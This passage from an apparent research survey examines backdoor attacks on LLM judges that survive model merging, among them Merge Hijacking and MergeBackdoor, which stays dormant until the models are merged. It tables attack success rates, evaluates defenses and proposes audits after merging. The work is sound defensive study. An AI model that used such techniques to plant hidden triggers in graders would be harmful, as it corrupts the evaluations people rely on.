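| Ordinary backdoor | 0% | 68.2%, 84.0%, 85.8% |
| BadMerging | 0% | 67.0%, 83.0%, 85.6% |
| LoBAM, stronger setting | 100% | 50.6%, 71.8%, 60.8% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 74.4%, 84.6%, 84.8% |

In the second row, an ordinary backdoor that had worked every time before merging never worked afterward, even when the poisoned model was merged with only two clean ones. LoBAM, another attack first built for image models, survived merging, but its malicious model got nothing right on its own task before the merge, so anyone who tested it would have rejected it.

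Merge Hijacking avoided that damage. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error of about 5 points for such a difference with 500 test inputs. An owner who checked only clean accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. With three other merging methods, the ASR was 91.8% to 96.8%.

Adding clean models did not help either, as the ASR stayed at 100% when Yuan and colleagues increased the number of merged models from two to six. Lowering the malicious model's share of the merge eventually stopped the backdoor, but a 20% share still gave a high ASR. At the shares where the backdoor failed, the merged model also performed close to chance on the malicious model's task, so the owner would have lost the skill they had downloaded that model for.

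When two malicious partners each used their own trigger and target answer, both backdoors worked in the merged model. In tests by Arora and colleagues, merging five backdoored models largely removed the backdoors, but those backdoors were not designed to survive merging.

Researchers disagree about how far such attacks extend to longer text. The conference reviewers of *RogueMerge* (2026) write that earlier merging attacks targeted classifiers and fail on models that generate text, partly because errors accumulate as the model writes. They credit RogueMerge with the first practical demonstration on such models, again with one malicious contributor. The main test by Yuan and colleagues did use classification tasks with very short answers. A judge writes a paragraph of feedback, but the attacker only needs to change the score at the end, so an attack that works on short answers might be enough.

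### Other defenses against Merge Hijacking

Yuan and colleagues also tried three defenses on the merged model and concluded that none worked well. For the first, they paraphrased the input with GPT-3.5-turbo. The second, CleanGen, compares the model's output with a reference model's during generation and replaces suspicious words with the reference model's. The third, fine-pruning, trains the merged model on some clean data and then removes part of its weights.

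| Defense | ASR without it | ASR with it | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 100% | 38.4–45.0% | 1.8 points |
| CleanGen, attacker wants a fixed word | 100% | 0% | 28.0 points |
| CleanGen, attacker wants the wrong label | 95.8–96.4% | 70.0–72.4% | 23.2 points |
| Fine-pruning | 100% | 100% | 2.8 points |

Their verdict on paraphrasing is too harsh, since it stopped more than half of the attacks and barely affected honest inputs. Still, a rewriter should drop a meaningless word almost every time, and this one left the attack working on about two inputs in five. Perhaps it kept the trigger "MG" because it looked like an abbreviation. A defender who only looks for suspicious gaps between scores could do better than these figures by rewriting each input several times. If each rewrite independently kept the trigger 40% of the time, at least one of three rewrites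 would lose it 94% of the time.

CleanGen's perfect result against the fixed word probably would not carry over to a judge. The word "merging" is an absurd answer to a question about hate speech, so it is easily flagged by comparison with a reference model. A wrong label is a plausible output, and so is a score of 5 for an answer that deserved a 2. The wrong-label row is therefore a better guide to how CleanGen would perform on a judge, and there it left most of the backdoor in place and greatly reduced accuracy.

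The fine-pruning test used only 300 clean examples, 100 from each task, so it measures a quick repair by someone who has just merged downloaded models. It is weak evidence of what a judge's developer could do with tens of thousands of trusted grading examples, although Lethe also found one backdoor that long fine-tuning on clean data could not remove.

### Models that are harmless until merged

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Purity to Peril* that testing every model before merging and discarding any that reacts to a trigger is not a sufficient defense. Their attack, MergeBackdoor, produces models that each behave normally even when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is no better than random guessing on the separate models but close to 100% after they are merged.

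Merging one bad model with others can spread the damage. MergeBackdoor instead prepares models that are harmless until someone merges them. The tests covered image classifiers, BERT, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with 12 datasets and four merging methods. Existing detectors did not reliably find anything wrong with the separate models. The backdoor also survived when the prepared models were merged with additional ones.

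The attacker has to get more than one prepared model into the same merge, which *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* calls unrealistic in practice. This objection is weaker for judges because few people publish fine-tuned judges for any one base model. An attacker who uploaded two under different account names might supply a large share of the judges an owner could find.

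According to the same 2026 paper, a single model can carry a backdoor that stays dormant until someone merges that model with ordinary ones, after which a trigger makes the merged model answer harmful requests.

### Testing the merged judge

Wang and colleagues recommend checking the merged model as a defense, and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* recommends auditing both before and after merging. An audit after merging is the only way to catch a backdoor that did not exist before merging, but auditors still have to find an unknown trigger.

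A judge's owner still has the separate judges and can have all of them, along with the merged judge, score the same sample of real answers from each candidate. If the separate judges give a candidate's answers about 2 and the merged judge gives them about 5, merging has activated a behavior that the separate judges did not show. If one separate judge also gives them about 5 while the others give about 2, that judge probably brought the backdoor into the merge.

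Merging also shifts the scores of honest candidates, so the owner should compare the average shift for each candidate. If the merged judge scores most candidates 0.2 points higher than its parts do, but one candidate 2.5 points higher, the owner should examine that candidate's answers more closely. No published study seems to have tried this test. Scoring one answer in 50 with each of three parts would add 6% to the number of judge calls.

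The comparison has two gaps. An attacker could leave the trigger out until the audit is over, so the owner would have to keep sampling while the judge is in use. Some of the merged models, such as a mathematics model added for its knowledge, may also be unable to grade, in which case only the models that are judges can serve as a baseline.

### Linear Feature Path Minimization

*From Parameters to Feature Space* proposes a repair for merged models that may contain a merge-surviving backdoor. The method, Linear Feature Path Minimization, trains one extra model and merges it in:

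$$\theta'=\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta\theta_{\text{merged}}+\alpha\,\Delta\theta_{\text{anti}}$$

Here θ₀ is the base model, each Δθ is the change that training or merging made to it, and α sets the strength of the repair. The extra model learns to answer correctly when the defender perturbs inputs to imitate an unknown trigger. It is a clean partner like the one in Lethe, but is also trained against backdoors. The defender needs some clean data but doesn't need to know the trigger.

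The tests used CLIP image classifiers that combined six tasks. The table gives the ASR on the target task and the clean accuracy averaged over all six.

| | BadMerging: ASR | BadMerging: clean accuracy | Adaptive attack: ASR | Adaptive attack: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, no repair | 98.42% | 63.62% | 99.96% | 62.69% |
| Subtracting a planted backdoor | 64.18% | 42.85% | 80.06% | 44.01% |
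| Linear Feature Path Minimization | 0.49% | 58.67% | 2.38% | 57.09% |

The second row shows the method of Pawlak and colleagues, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points here, compared with less than half a point in their own tests.

The new method lost only 5 points of accuracy on average, but accuracy fell from 62.16% to 45.66% on satellite images and from 43.05% to 33.28% on traffic signs, while four other tasks lost 3 points or less. A judge with similarly uneven losses might have acceptable average accuracy but be useless for one kind of question, so its owner should check accuracy separately for each type of task.

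Few defenses against merging attacks have been tested against an adaptive attack, so this test counts in the method's favor. But the same team designed both the attack and the defense, and Nasr and colleagues found that defenses that looked strong in their developers' tests often failed against attacks designed by others. The method also perturbs images in a way that has no direct equivalent in text, and the paper leaves other kinds of task to future work. It is worth trying on an LLM judge but is not yet ready to use as a defense.

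### Where the partners come from

For an owner who wants to clean a suspect judge, downloading partners exchanges one risk for another. Suppose the judge has a 5% chance of carrying an ordinary backdoor, which merging would remove, and each downloaded partner has a probability q of carrying one that survives. With k partners, the chance of ending up with a backdoor is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With three partners, this is above 5% once q exceeds 1.7%. With six, q only has to exceed 0.85%. Nobody knows the true value of q. It is probably small for judges at present, but even a small q can make the defense backfire.

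Whether the usual advice to merge more models works therefore depends on the attack. More partners weaken an ordinary backdoor, but they did nothing against Merge Hijacking, and each additional download is another chance to introduce a similar backdoor. The partners should at least come from separate sources, which is hard to verify on public platforms. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has more than 160 merged descendants on Hugging Face, so two models with different names and uploaders may contain the same component.

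Merging a judge with models that are not judges, such as the mathematics and code models in *DogeRM*, is also risky. *DogeRM* averages most of the weights but keeps the reward model's own final layer, which turns internal features into a score. A malicious partner could not replace that layer but could change the features it receives. This resembles BadMerging's attack on tasks the attacker did not contribute, though no one has tried it on a reward model.

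Tong and colleagues count the existing practice of merging judges in the defense's favor, but it would also give an attacker a way in. An owner who merges for convenience has less reason to suspect the other model than an owner who merges for safety.

An owner who trains the merge partners, as in Lethe, avoids most of this risk. But merging with those partners doesn't make a downloaded judge safe, because Merge Hijacking's backdoor survived merging with clean models. An owner who downloaded the judge would do better to replace it than to rely on merging.

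The risk is lowest when the owner fine-tunes both the judge and its partners. The attacks in this section all need control over a model's training, while BadJudge's minimal and partial attackers control only some of the data. Those attackers would have to make a backdoor survive merging without the techniques that made Merge Hijacking work, and in that study the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell from 100% to 0. The partners would still need training data from a different source than the judge's.
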